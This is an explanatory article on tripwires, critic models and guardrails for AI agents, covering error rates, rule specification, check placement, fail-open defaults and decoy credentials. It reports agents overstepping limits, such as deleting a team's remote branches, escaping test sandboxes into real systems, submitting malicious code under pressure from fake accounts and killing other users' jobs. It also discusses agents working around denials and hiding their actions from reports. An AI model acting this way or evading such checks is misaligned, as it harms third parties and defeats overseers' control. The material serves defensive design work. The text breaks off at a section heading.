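# Tripwires and critic models as safety checks on AI systems: design, configuration and adversarial testing

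## What tripwires and critics are, and how their errors are measured

A tripwire is an automatic check that blocks, pauses or stops an AI system when a set condition holds. A critic is a model used to find faults in another model's output or proposed action. Developers use both on systems whose behaviour they cannot guarantee. These are now often agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Both tripwires and critics miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones, and a large part of building them well is measuring how often each error happens.

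In a case reported by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project. Local branches exist only on one programmer's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out the ones that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. No check was in place to block the command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has one, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the branch deletion as an example of what the check should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

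Claude Code's older safeguard was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. In the newer auto mode, a second model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March and records its release to all users on 10 July. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans now get it by default.

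### The parts of a check

A tripwire triggers an automatic response when a condition is met. Its detector decides whether the condition is met by turning a piece of text, a proposed action or the model's internal state into a score or a yes or no. If the detector gives a score, somebody has to pick the threshold above which the alarm goes off. A detector can be as simple as a counter. In auto mode, for example, three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, stop the model and bring in a person.

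A critic's task is harder because it must read another model's work and report what is wrong with it. The report may go to a human who is free to ignore it. A critic that can approve or block an agent's action before the action runs is a reviewer. The check in the branch case is therefore a reviewer, and it is also a tripwire because its verdict takes effect automatically.

Terminology varies across the literature. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "monitoring" for detection and response together, and calls the detecting model a "judge". *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the term "watchdog models" and distinguishes between blocking an action before it runs and letting it run, then shutting the system down once the problem is detected. The distinction matters in practice because shutting the agent down after the deletion would not have restored the branches,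 though it might have saved the next repository.

"Adversarial critic" can mean a critic trained or instructed to find fault with the work of the model it judges, or a critic that attackers have tested by trying to get bad work past it. Both meanings matter here because a critic that is good at finding honest mistakes may still fail against someone who is trying to fool it.

### How they differ from refusal training and sandboxes

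Developers already train most commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a different kind of safeguard. The same network does the work and decides whether to do it, so anyone who persuades it to comply has defeated the safeguard. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that certain patterns of dialogue could get models of that time to cooperate with nearly any task, and that nobody had found a way to make refusals reliable without making models refuse almost everything. The branch case shows a different gap. The request wasn't dangerous, so the agent had no reason to refuse it, but the agent went too far in carrying it out.

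A check outside the model can be useful without being smarter than the model, because it can work from different information. Claude Code's reviewer, for instance, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision.

A sandbox is also outside the model, but it is an isolated environment with limits fixed in advance, such as no network access, and involves no judgment. Such a sandbox would have protected the branches, but it would also have prevented the agent from sending finished work to the team's server, which users often want. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

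*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product it checked in a public database of security flaws had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. The paper recommends stacking several dissimilar barriers and putting tripwires among them. An AI system that broke through one layer would then set off an alarm before it reached the next, and it could not keep its progress from one attempt to another.

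### Where the word comes from

The word "tripwire" came to computing through security. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes a program called Tripwire, released from Purdue University on 2 November 1992. After a break-in, it helped Unix administrators find which of tens of thousands of files the intruder had altered.

The administrator first runs Tripwire on a clean system, and it stores a database of every listed file's attributes along with a checksum or cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. The administrator should then store the database where an intruder cannot change it, such as on a read-only floppy disk. On each later run, the program builds a new database, compares it with the old one and lists the files that have appeared, vanished or changed. It leaves out changes that the administrator has marked as normal, such as a log file getting longer. By early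 1994, its makers had received reports of at least seven cases in which it had alerted administrators to intruders. In at least two, the intruders had replaced numerous system programs and libraries with malicious versions.

This original Tripwire detected changes and reported them but did not block anything. A person had to read the report and act on it, although a terse output mode let a script do this instead. The makers worried about noise from the start. They thought a checker that produced three hundred lines of output per machine per day would be self-defeating, because no administrator would keep reading it.

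The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an automatic response in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about the prospect of machines far more capable than people. His tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down on signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study the recordings before deciding whether to restart it. The summary of the book published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, sets out his three kinds:

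- Behavioural tripwires watch what the system does. Detectors around a confined AI might pick up an attempt at radio communication, or the use of a fake internet connection (a decoy) that leads only to the off switch.
- Ability tripwires watch what the system can do. Automated tests run at frequent intervals, and if the system improves unexpectedly fast or comes close to a dangerous level of skill, the project slows or stops it.
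- Content tripwires watch what goes on inside. A change in how the system represents its final goals could trigger a shutdown, and so, more ambitiously, could the first signs of a plan to deceive.

Bostrom did not think any of this would hold a full superintelligence, since people could hardly be sure that it would not find a way around a tripwire they had designed. He valued tripwires as an extra precaution during development. He meant methods that limit what a system can do to supplement, not replace, the work of giving it acceptable goals, which most people now call alignment. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares such limits to slowing down AI research, because both give people time to look for a better solution. Grace also acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, because a system under control might do useful work in the meantime.

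His second reservation, which applies equally to weaker systems, was that a tripwire is only as useful as the response to it. If impatient managers switch the system back on, or make a token change so that the alarm does not go off next time, they have gained no safety, even though the tripwire worked. Babcock and colleagues had a similar concern about false alarms, which could lead developers to ignore or disable a tripwire.

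Babcock and colleagues also distinguished semantic from technical tripwires, a distinction that cuts across Bostrom's three kinds. A semantic tripwire refers to the contents of a system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, while a technical tripwire refers only to facts about how the program runs, such as whether it has modified its own code. In 2017 they advised researchers to work on technical tripwires because nobody could yet say what algorithms an advanced AI would use, so there was nothing definite for a semantic tripwire to check. Language models have changed this somewhat, because they often write out their reasoning before they act, and small classifiers called probes can detect some of what they compute internally.

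Bostrom's sense of the word is still in use. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and automatically shuts it down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) applies the term to monitoring for dangerous "thoughts" or actions. Checks in actual use are usually more limited, blocking a single action or answer. They tend to target misuse and honest mistakes at least as much as a system with its own aims. Policy writers, including Karnofsky, use "tripwire capabilities" differently, to mean abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that trigger a developer's commitment to have stronger safeguards in place.

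### Counting the errors

Suppose a reviewer scores 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are harmful, and raises an alarm on every score above its threshold. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 20%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

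The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alarm, which is different from the share of alarms that are wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is 5%, but 36% of the alarms are wrong because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. If harm were rarer and the detector no better, precision, the share of alarms that are right, would fall further. Overall accuracy is also misleading when most actions are harmless. This check gets 93.5% of its verdicts right, but a check that never raised an alarm would get 90%.

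Precision also determines how often the person answering the alarms finds a real problem. Claude Code's old permission requests are a rough example. Users accepted 93% of them, so if each request counts as an alarm, at most 7% of the alarms pointed to anything users thought worth stopping. This probably helps explain why people stopped reading the requests.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the same reviewer might catch 95 of the 100 harmful actions but flag 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Recall rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 20%, and only about a third of the alarms are correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that the recall of the whole system is critical because monitoring may be the last line of defence against a misbehaving model. It adds that precision and efficiency must also improve,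 or the overhead will make monitoring infeasible.

Since every threshold gives a different pair of error rates, researchers often want one number that summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. They usually use AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

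AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely has an AUROC of 1. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, and the table is enough to work out the order of some of them. Each of the 80 harmful actions that set off the alarm must have scored above each of the 855 harmless ones that did not, so at least 68,400 pairs, or 76%, are in the right order. Each of the 20 missed harmful actions must have scored below each of the 45 false alarms, so at least 900 pairs, or 1%, are in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore between 0.76 and 0.99, and calculating it exactly requires the full list of scores.

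Two detectors can have the same AUROC but perform very differently at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores half the harmful actions above everything else and scatters the rest evenly among the harmless ones. Another scores half the harmless actions below everything else and mixes the rest evenly with the harmful ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. In a set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless actions, the first can catch 50 harmful actions without any false alarms, while the second has to flag about 225 harmless actions to catch the same number. Anyone who plans to run a check at a low false positive rate should ask for its recall at that rate, whatever its AUROC.

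Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode's reviewer, which has two stages, a fast filter and then a slower model that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the false positive rate was 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for the two stages together. But adding the second stage also raised the false negative rate, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions. These were actions like the branch deletion, which were meant to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

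The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The published figures do not give the precision of the reviewer's alarms, because the false positives and the misses come from separate datasets and the base rate of overeager actions in ordinary use is missing.

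Anthropic considers the 17% a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent with every permission check turned off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reading each command carefully before approving it.

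## Specifying a tripwire: what sets it off, where it sits and what it does

Suppose a company lets an agent read its internal documents and email files to people outside. One day the agent sends the auditors the quarterly accounts, as asked. The next day it attaches the salary list by mistake. Anyone building a tripwire to stop the second email but not the first has five decisions to make: which harm to prevent, which observable event will stand for it, where the check runs, what happens when it goes off, and what happens when the check itself breaks. For this agent, the answers might be:

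| Decision | Specification for the file-sending agent |
|---|---|
| Harm | A confidential file, or information taken from one, reaches someone outside the company who has no right to it. |
| Event | The agent calls the email tool with an outside recipient, and the message or attachment contains confidential material, something derived from it, or material with no label. |
| Position | Around the email tool. The check finishes before the tool runs. |
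| Response | Confidential material: block the email, give the agent the reason and allow two more attempts, then end the run and alert a person. Unlabelled material: pause and show a person the file and the recipient. Anything else: send it and keep a log. |
| Failure of the check | Send nothing. Hold the email in a queue until the check works again, and let the agent carry on with work that stays inside the company. |

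### Turning a harm into an event

A program cannot detect the harm in the first row directly, because the auditors' right to a file may depend on a contract or a phone agreement, and neither appears in a call to the email tool. The call does contain an address and an attachment, and the attachment may have a label, so the developer has to define the event using those.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a hazard analysis method used in aviation to work back from harms to the events that could cause them. The developer lists everyone the system affects, asks what each of them values, and treats the loss of any of those things as a possible harm. The developer then works out which of the system's behaviours could cause each loss, and writes requirements against the ones that matter enough.

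Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. Requiring such emails to contain only essential details would forbid this, but a program can't reliably determine which details are essential. Doshi and colleagues therefore restate the requirement as a rule about data. Details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, information derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

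A program can enforce that rule if the data has labels. Doshi and colleagues want the tools that supply the data to label it too, and to be able to use the label "unsure", which triggers a request for confirmation. An automated analyser checked a formal model of the system and found leaks without the rules but none with them. But this protection depends on correct labels. If someone at the company marks the salary list as public, the program will let it through.

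*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small programming language for specifying the events that set off a tripwire. Each rule names a trigger, which determines when to check, then the conditions that must hold and the response. In the paper's sample rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Without the condition, the user would have to confirm every transfer, including routine ones to verified family members.

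Conditions can list what is allowed or what is forbidden, and the choice determines what happens in cases nobody thought of. One of the AgentSpec rules stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, so it protects a laptop even if the rule's author never thought about laptops. A list of forbidden objects would protect the laptop only if the author had included it. A list of approved recipients would make the file-sending agent ask too often, while a list of banned ones would let it send too freely. With the AgentSpec rules switched on, the robot carried out no hazardous task in any of ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

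The event that sets off a tripwire can also occur without the harm it is meant to catch. When Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, their rules flagged 333 of the programs it tried to run. The researchers inspected these and let 58 through as harmless, including all 24 flagged for unpacking stored data in an unsafe way. Every test began with a risky instruction, so the share of needless alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work.

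They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, these rules had a precision of 95.56% but a recall of 70.96%, so they missed nearly three in ten hazardous cases. On those figures, a developer who has a model draft the rules should spend most of the review looking for missing rules rather than wrong ones.

Some harms come from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. The agent could read the salary list, copy the figures into a new spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet, and a check that looked at each call separately might find nothing wrong. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such violations. It records the inputs and outputs of each tool call so that it can follow data from one call to the next. Before a new call runs, the monitor adds it to the record and uses a constraint solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical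 conditions can all hold at once) to test whether the whole sequence still complies with the policy. If it doesn't, the monitor blocks the new call and identifies the calls responsible for the violation.

On 152 labelled agent runs, the monitor had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 15.8 points higher than that of the best alternative. But the monitor can only analyse calls it has recorded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't observe copying that happens inside a script the agent runs.

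### Where the check runs

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has checks at each of the main positions. OpenAI calls the checks guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail on a user's request or on an agent's answer is a function that returns a result with a field named "tripwireTriggered". If the value is true, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. Here is how each position would work out for the file-sending agent:

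| Position | What the check sees | Weakness for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The user's request | "Send the auditors what they need" does not reveal which file the agent will choose. |
| Alongside the model call | The same request | The agent may send the file before the check has finished. |
| On the final output | The agent's closing answer | The email has already gone. |
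| Around each tool call | The recipient and the attachment | The file may leave by a route that does not use this tool. |

A blocking check runs before the model call, and nothing else starts until it finishes. A blocked request therefore uses no model time and triggers no tools, but every harmless request has to wait. A parallel check starts with the agent and adds little or no delay, but by the time it goes off, the model may already have consumed tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) or run tools. The SDK runs checks on the user's input in parallel by default. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text, since the application can discard an answer it has not yet shown. But an agent with an email tool could send a harmful email before the check stops it.

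Chains of agents create another gap, because input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last. Suppose a manager agent takes the request, passes it to a mailing agent and then writes the reply to the user. A developer might sensibly attach an input guardrail to the mailing agent, since that is the one that can do damage, but the guardrail would never run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

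Tool guardrails run on every call to the tool they're attached to, whichever agent makes it. If a guardrail runs before the tool, it can allow the call, reject it with a message to the agent, or raise an error that stops the run. If it runs afterwards, it can replace the tool's output, for example to keep a password out of the agent's context, but it can't undo what the tool did.

Tool guardrails apply to tools that the developer defines as functions, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches. If the file-sending agent also has the built-in shell, it can upload the salary list with a single command, and the guardrail on the email tool will not run. The developer has to prevent this another way, such as by cutting off the shell's network access.

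A check can be in the right place and still have the wrong logic. OpenAI illustrates input guardrails with a customer support agent that should refuse to do maths homework. In the sample code in *Guardrails and human review*, the tripwire goes off when the checking model decides that a request is homework. The sample in *Guardrails* reverses the condition, so homework gets through and every other request sets off the tripwire. Testing the check on one request that should trigger it and one that shouldn't would reveal the mistake.

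### What happens when it goes off

The mildest response is to log the violation and continue. OpenAI publishes a separate library, also called Guardrails, that adds ready-made checks to model calls. A violation blocks the call by default, but OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that suppresses the block and leaves the developer to handle the result. This is useful for a new check, because the developer can count its false alarms on real traffic before letting it block calls. Logging alone does not prevent anything, so for the file-sending agent it would only record leaks after they happened.

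A warning goes to the agent, which can ignore it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in which agents could consult a forecast of an action's consequences before deciding whether to take it. On digital office tasks, the forecasts slightly improved compliance with safety rules for two of four models and worsened it for the other two. Agents that consulted a forecast nearly always changed their action, but the new action was safer in at most a fifth of cases. Advice alone therefore seems too weak to prevent serious harm.

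Blocking the action is stronger, and the developer then has to decide what the agent should do next. Ending the run at the first alarm is simple, but it leaves the legitimate part of the task unfinished. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares this with blocking only the unsafe call and giving the agent the checker's feedback. The agents faced prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Ending the run made them safer, but they completed noticeably fewer of their legitimate tasks. Blocking with feedback improved both safety and task completion.

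*LEANGUARD* (2026) measures the effect of feedback by comparing a bare refusal with one that includes the reason. Agents given a bare refusal often tried the same call again. Adding the reason cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. It also helped agents recover, for example by looking up a user or obtaining a missing confirmation and then reissuing the call. Recovery remained rare, though, rising from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

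Feedback can also help an agent get around a check, a risk that these averages don't show. If the email tool explains why it rejected an attachment, the agent learns what to change to get it accepted, and renaming the file might be enough. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer's denials come with an instruction meant to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround after a denial. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user.

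Most designs that let a blocked agent try again limit the number of attempts. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, a blocked agent proposes a new action from the same state, and the run fails if the checker approves nothing within a fixed number of tries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check that, at the limit, blocks the tool call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and feedback so far. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after repeated denials.

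In a chat application, the developer also has to remove blocked messages from the conversation history. OpenAI's library leaves the application to manage that history. If the application saves a user's message before the check has finished, a blocked message stays in the history and goes to the model on every later turn.

Pausing for a person suits cases that the check can't settle. In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state to the application. The application can store the state and resume the same run once someone approves or rejects the call, even the next day. Too many pauses would bring back the problem with Claude Code's old permission requests, so Doshi and colleagues reserve confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes actions and let fixed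 rules permit or deny everything else. The specification at the start of this section likewise pauses only for unlabelled files.

### Steering to a safe state

Blocking and pausing work only when doing nothing is safe. Leaving an email unsent is safe, but when a car is heading for an obstacle, a check that stops the agent from acting may cause a crash. A check for such a system needs a safe action to substitute, which the developer can sometimes write in advance. For example, one AgentSpec rule makes an autonomous vehicle adopt safer following, yielding and overtaking distances whenever the vehicle in front comes within ten metres.

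In other settings the right action depends on the situation, and the check has to intervene early enough for that action to work. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, borrow a solution from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits. They start with a margin, written ℓ(s), which measures how far a state of the world s is from failure and becomes negative once failure has occurred. The value of the agent's current situation is then

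V = max over all ways of acting ( min over all future steps t of ℓ(s at step t) )

The inner part finds how close a given way of acting ever comes to failure, and the outer part picks the way of acting that stays furthest from it. If V is zero or more, the agent can still avoid failure. If V is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The paper's shopping experiment shows the difference. An agent had to bring a cart of seven items, worth $469.89, under a budget of $50, and could remove at most five items before checkout. The margin was the budget minus the total at checkout. An unprotected Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It had two removals left but could no longer meet the budget, because the two cheapest items still in the cart cost $16.99 and $34.00, 99 cents too much. It checked out at $118.98. A check on the final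 total would have caught the failure only at the end, whereas V turned negative at the third removal.

V can rarely be calculated exactly, so Pandya and colleagues use trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate it from text descriptions. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor and a fallback policy that learn together. The monitor estimates the value of taking the agent's proposed action and then acting as safely as possible. If the estimate is above zero, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy supplies a different action.

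A test in simulated driving compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, that had been retrained for the task and could only stop the car. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, and the car reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail. ReGuard had the highest rate of safe arrivals with all three of the agents it protected. Giving LlamaGuard a recovery policy hardly helped, because it had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash immediately, and by then it was usually too late to steer away. A developer who wants a tripwire to do more than stop the system therefore has to choose the triggering event and the response together, because the response determines how early the alarm must come.

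However, ReGuard was unreliable. When it drove the car itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions that ended in failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In the shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts under budget, but GPT-4o did equally well without special training. The method also needs a simulator that reports harmful outcomes accurately and a fixed definition of failure. Driving and shopping budgets meet those conditions better than a company's email, where no simulator can determine whether a recipient should have received a file.

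Without such a simulator, a developer can ask a general language model to predict the consequences of an action. Zhao and colleagues also tested this approach, letting the predictions block an action and force the agent to revise it. On office tasks, compliance with safety rules rose by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four models, though three of them completed fewer tasks. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety fell for three of the four models. Runs with these checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens as runs without prediction on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

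The predictions also became less reliable further into the future, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to catch delayed harm. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so at least part of the benefit may come from just making the agent reconsider. A prompt that uses less compute might do that too. For an irreversible action such as emailing a file, a simple safe state is easier to justify than a forecast. The tripwire can save the email as a draft for the user to send.

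### When the check itself fails

Checks are software, and they break. The model behind a check may be overloaded, the network may drop, or someone may mistype a setting. A check fails open if the system carries on without it, and fails closed if the system stops until the check is working again.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guardrail cannot run, the library continues and returns a tripwire value of false. OpenAI's *Quickstart* described this default in 2025, and its current edition and OpenAI's *typescript quickstart* describe the same behaviour. Developers who want errors to stop the system have to turn on a strict mode.

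The documentation calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". "Fail-safe" is misleading, because engineers normally use it for a device that moves to a safe condition when it breaks, such as a train brake that engages when it loses air pressure. In the library's default mode, a failure leaves the service running without protection.

A check that fails open may also stop working without anyone noticing. OpenAI's example of an error is an invalid model name. A developer who makes that mistake gets the value false on every request, the same value a working check returns when it finds nothing wrong. An application that looks only at this value would report no violations for as long as the mistake lasted. If a check has to fail open, the developer should at least record errors separately from clean results and raise an alarm when errors become frequent.

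OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* takes the opposite approach for cybersecurity agents. It tells developers to check each sensitive call against the written scope of the job, including its target and time window, and to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The two positions are compatible because unchecked actions can do much more harm in some uses than in others. If a homework filter fails open for an hour, some pupils get help with algebra, whereas a security agent that runs unchecked for that long could damage systems its user has no permission to touch.

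If a check fails closed, an outage in the check stops the product too, and operators under pressure may switch the check off. Stopping only the risky action limits the disruption, which is why the file-sending agent's specification holds outgoing email but lets other work continue. An attacker who can make a check crash or time out can get past it if it fails open, but can only cause delay if it fails closed. Some products leave the choice to the customer. NVIDIA's *release notes* for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, for example, list an integration with an outside scanning service that a developer can set to fail open or closed.

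The check should also distinguish a timeout from a refusal. Otherwise an agent might abandon a good plan because a server was slow, and the developer's count of blocked actions would mix outages with refusals. Codex reports timeouts and refusals separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

Strict mode does not catch a check that runs without an error but produces no verdict. In OpenAI's homework example, the tripwire goes off only if the checking model's verdict is exactly "true", so a missing verdict lets the request through. For the file-sending agent, a safer condition is to send the email only when the check has returned an explicit approval.

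## Planting decoys and hidden tests

The tripwire for the file-sending agent was hard to specify largely because some events, such as an email to an outsider, can be innocent or harmful. A decoy is an object or opportunity with no legitimate use, so the detector only has to register that it was used. The company could plant a fake salary list among its documents and raise an alarm on any outgoing email that contains the fake figures. This check would work without identifying the recipient or verifying the file's label. It would not protect the real salary list, but it could reveal that the agent sends out files it has no reason to send.

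### From honeypots to tests of AI

Defenders have used decoys in computer security since at least the 1980s. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, was tracking an intruder who never stayed connected long enough for a phone trace. Stoll filled an account with invented documents about a military network, and the intruder stayed connected to read them. Later a stranger wrote to the laboratory asking for documents mentioned only in the fake files.

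In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy machine or account, and a honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password. Lance Spitzner, who popularised the term "honeytoken" in 2003, gave the example of a hospital that adds a record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. The patient doesn't exist, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping.

Bostrom applied the honeypot idea to AI with a fake internet connection that leads only to the off switch. But an AI agent is much more likely to touch a decoy innocently than an intruder, who has no legitimate reason to be on a honeypot. The agent's developer gives it access on purpose and often wants it to try another route when the first one fails.

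### Building a decoy

1. Choose an object with no innocent use, and define contact narrowly. An agent searching a folder may open every file in it, so opening a fake password file means little. Trying the password on a server means more.
2. Make it plausible. The name, date and location should resemble those of the real files nearby. But if a fake key carries the name of the project the agent is working on, the agent could reasonably think the key is meant for it.
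3. Record contact where the agent cannot alter the record, for example on the server that receives the fake password. Keep the agent's earlier and later actions too, because the contact is hard to interpret without them.
4. Keep it harmless. A fake credential should open nothing, or only an isolated account that logs what happens. A gap in a sandbox should lead to another closed environment.
5. Measure how often well-behaved agents touch it by accident.

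Several incidents in 2026 show how the fourth step can go wrong. They occurred during tests of hacking skill, but a sandbox with a deliberate gap carries a similar risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

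The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

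The fifth step matters because misbehaviour is rare. Let b be the base rate of misbehaviour, r the decoy's recall and q its false positive rate, which here means how often well-behaved runs touch it by accident. Then

precision = rb / (rb + q(1 − b))

Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve misbehaviour and half of those touch the decoy, which gives 50 correct alarms. If q, the share of well-behaved runs that touch the decoy, is 1%, there are also 999 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of all alarms are correct. If q is 0.01%, there are only about ten false alarms, and about 83% of all alarms are correct.

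Showing that the accident rate q is that low takes many test runs. If n well-behaved runs make no contact with the decoy, the 95% upper limit on q is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean runs show only that q is probably below 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs.

### What the use of a fake credential shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a new version of a program, and the server rejects the agent's credential with a permission error. The agent searches the machine, finds a fake administrator key in an old configuration file and tries it. The agent has overreached, because the user never authorised it to use that key. A developer has good reason to block this whatever the agent's motive, since the agent would have tried a real key too.

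The attempt does not by itself show hostile intent, because an agent that was only trying to fix the error might do exactly the same. In terms of probability,

odds of hostile to overeager after the attempt = odds before × P(attempt if hostile) / P(attempt if overeager)

If both kinds of agent would try the key 60% of the time, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Overeager agents are probably far more common, so overeagerness remains the better guess.

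Developers' published accounts of misbehaviour outside decoy tests fit this guess. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, seen in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, served the user's task rather than any independent goal. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher who asked an early version of that model to end one evaluation job. The model took down every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this "recklessness", but generally doesn't use the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

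Training may also encourage such behaviour. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that Claude has, at least in part, accidentally learned to use unintended strategies in faulty environments. A model trained that way may also exploit a gap in a sandbox.

The developer can learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the agent still uses the key:

| Circumstance | What using the key would suggest |
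|---|---|
| The task needs the access and no rule mentions the key | Overreach, with no sign of a further motive |
| A notice beside the key forbids agents to use it | Disregard of an explicit limit, though perhaps still for the sake of the task |
| The task succeeds without any error | A reason other than fixing the error |
| The agent leaves the key out of its report or deletes the log | Concealment, which is the most worrying of these signs |

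Even the last row needs careful interpretation, since agents also leave things out of reports for ordinary reasons. A pattern across many runs is better evidence than one omission.

### The weakened-sandbox results

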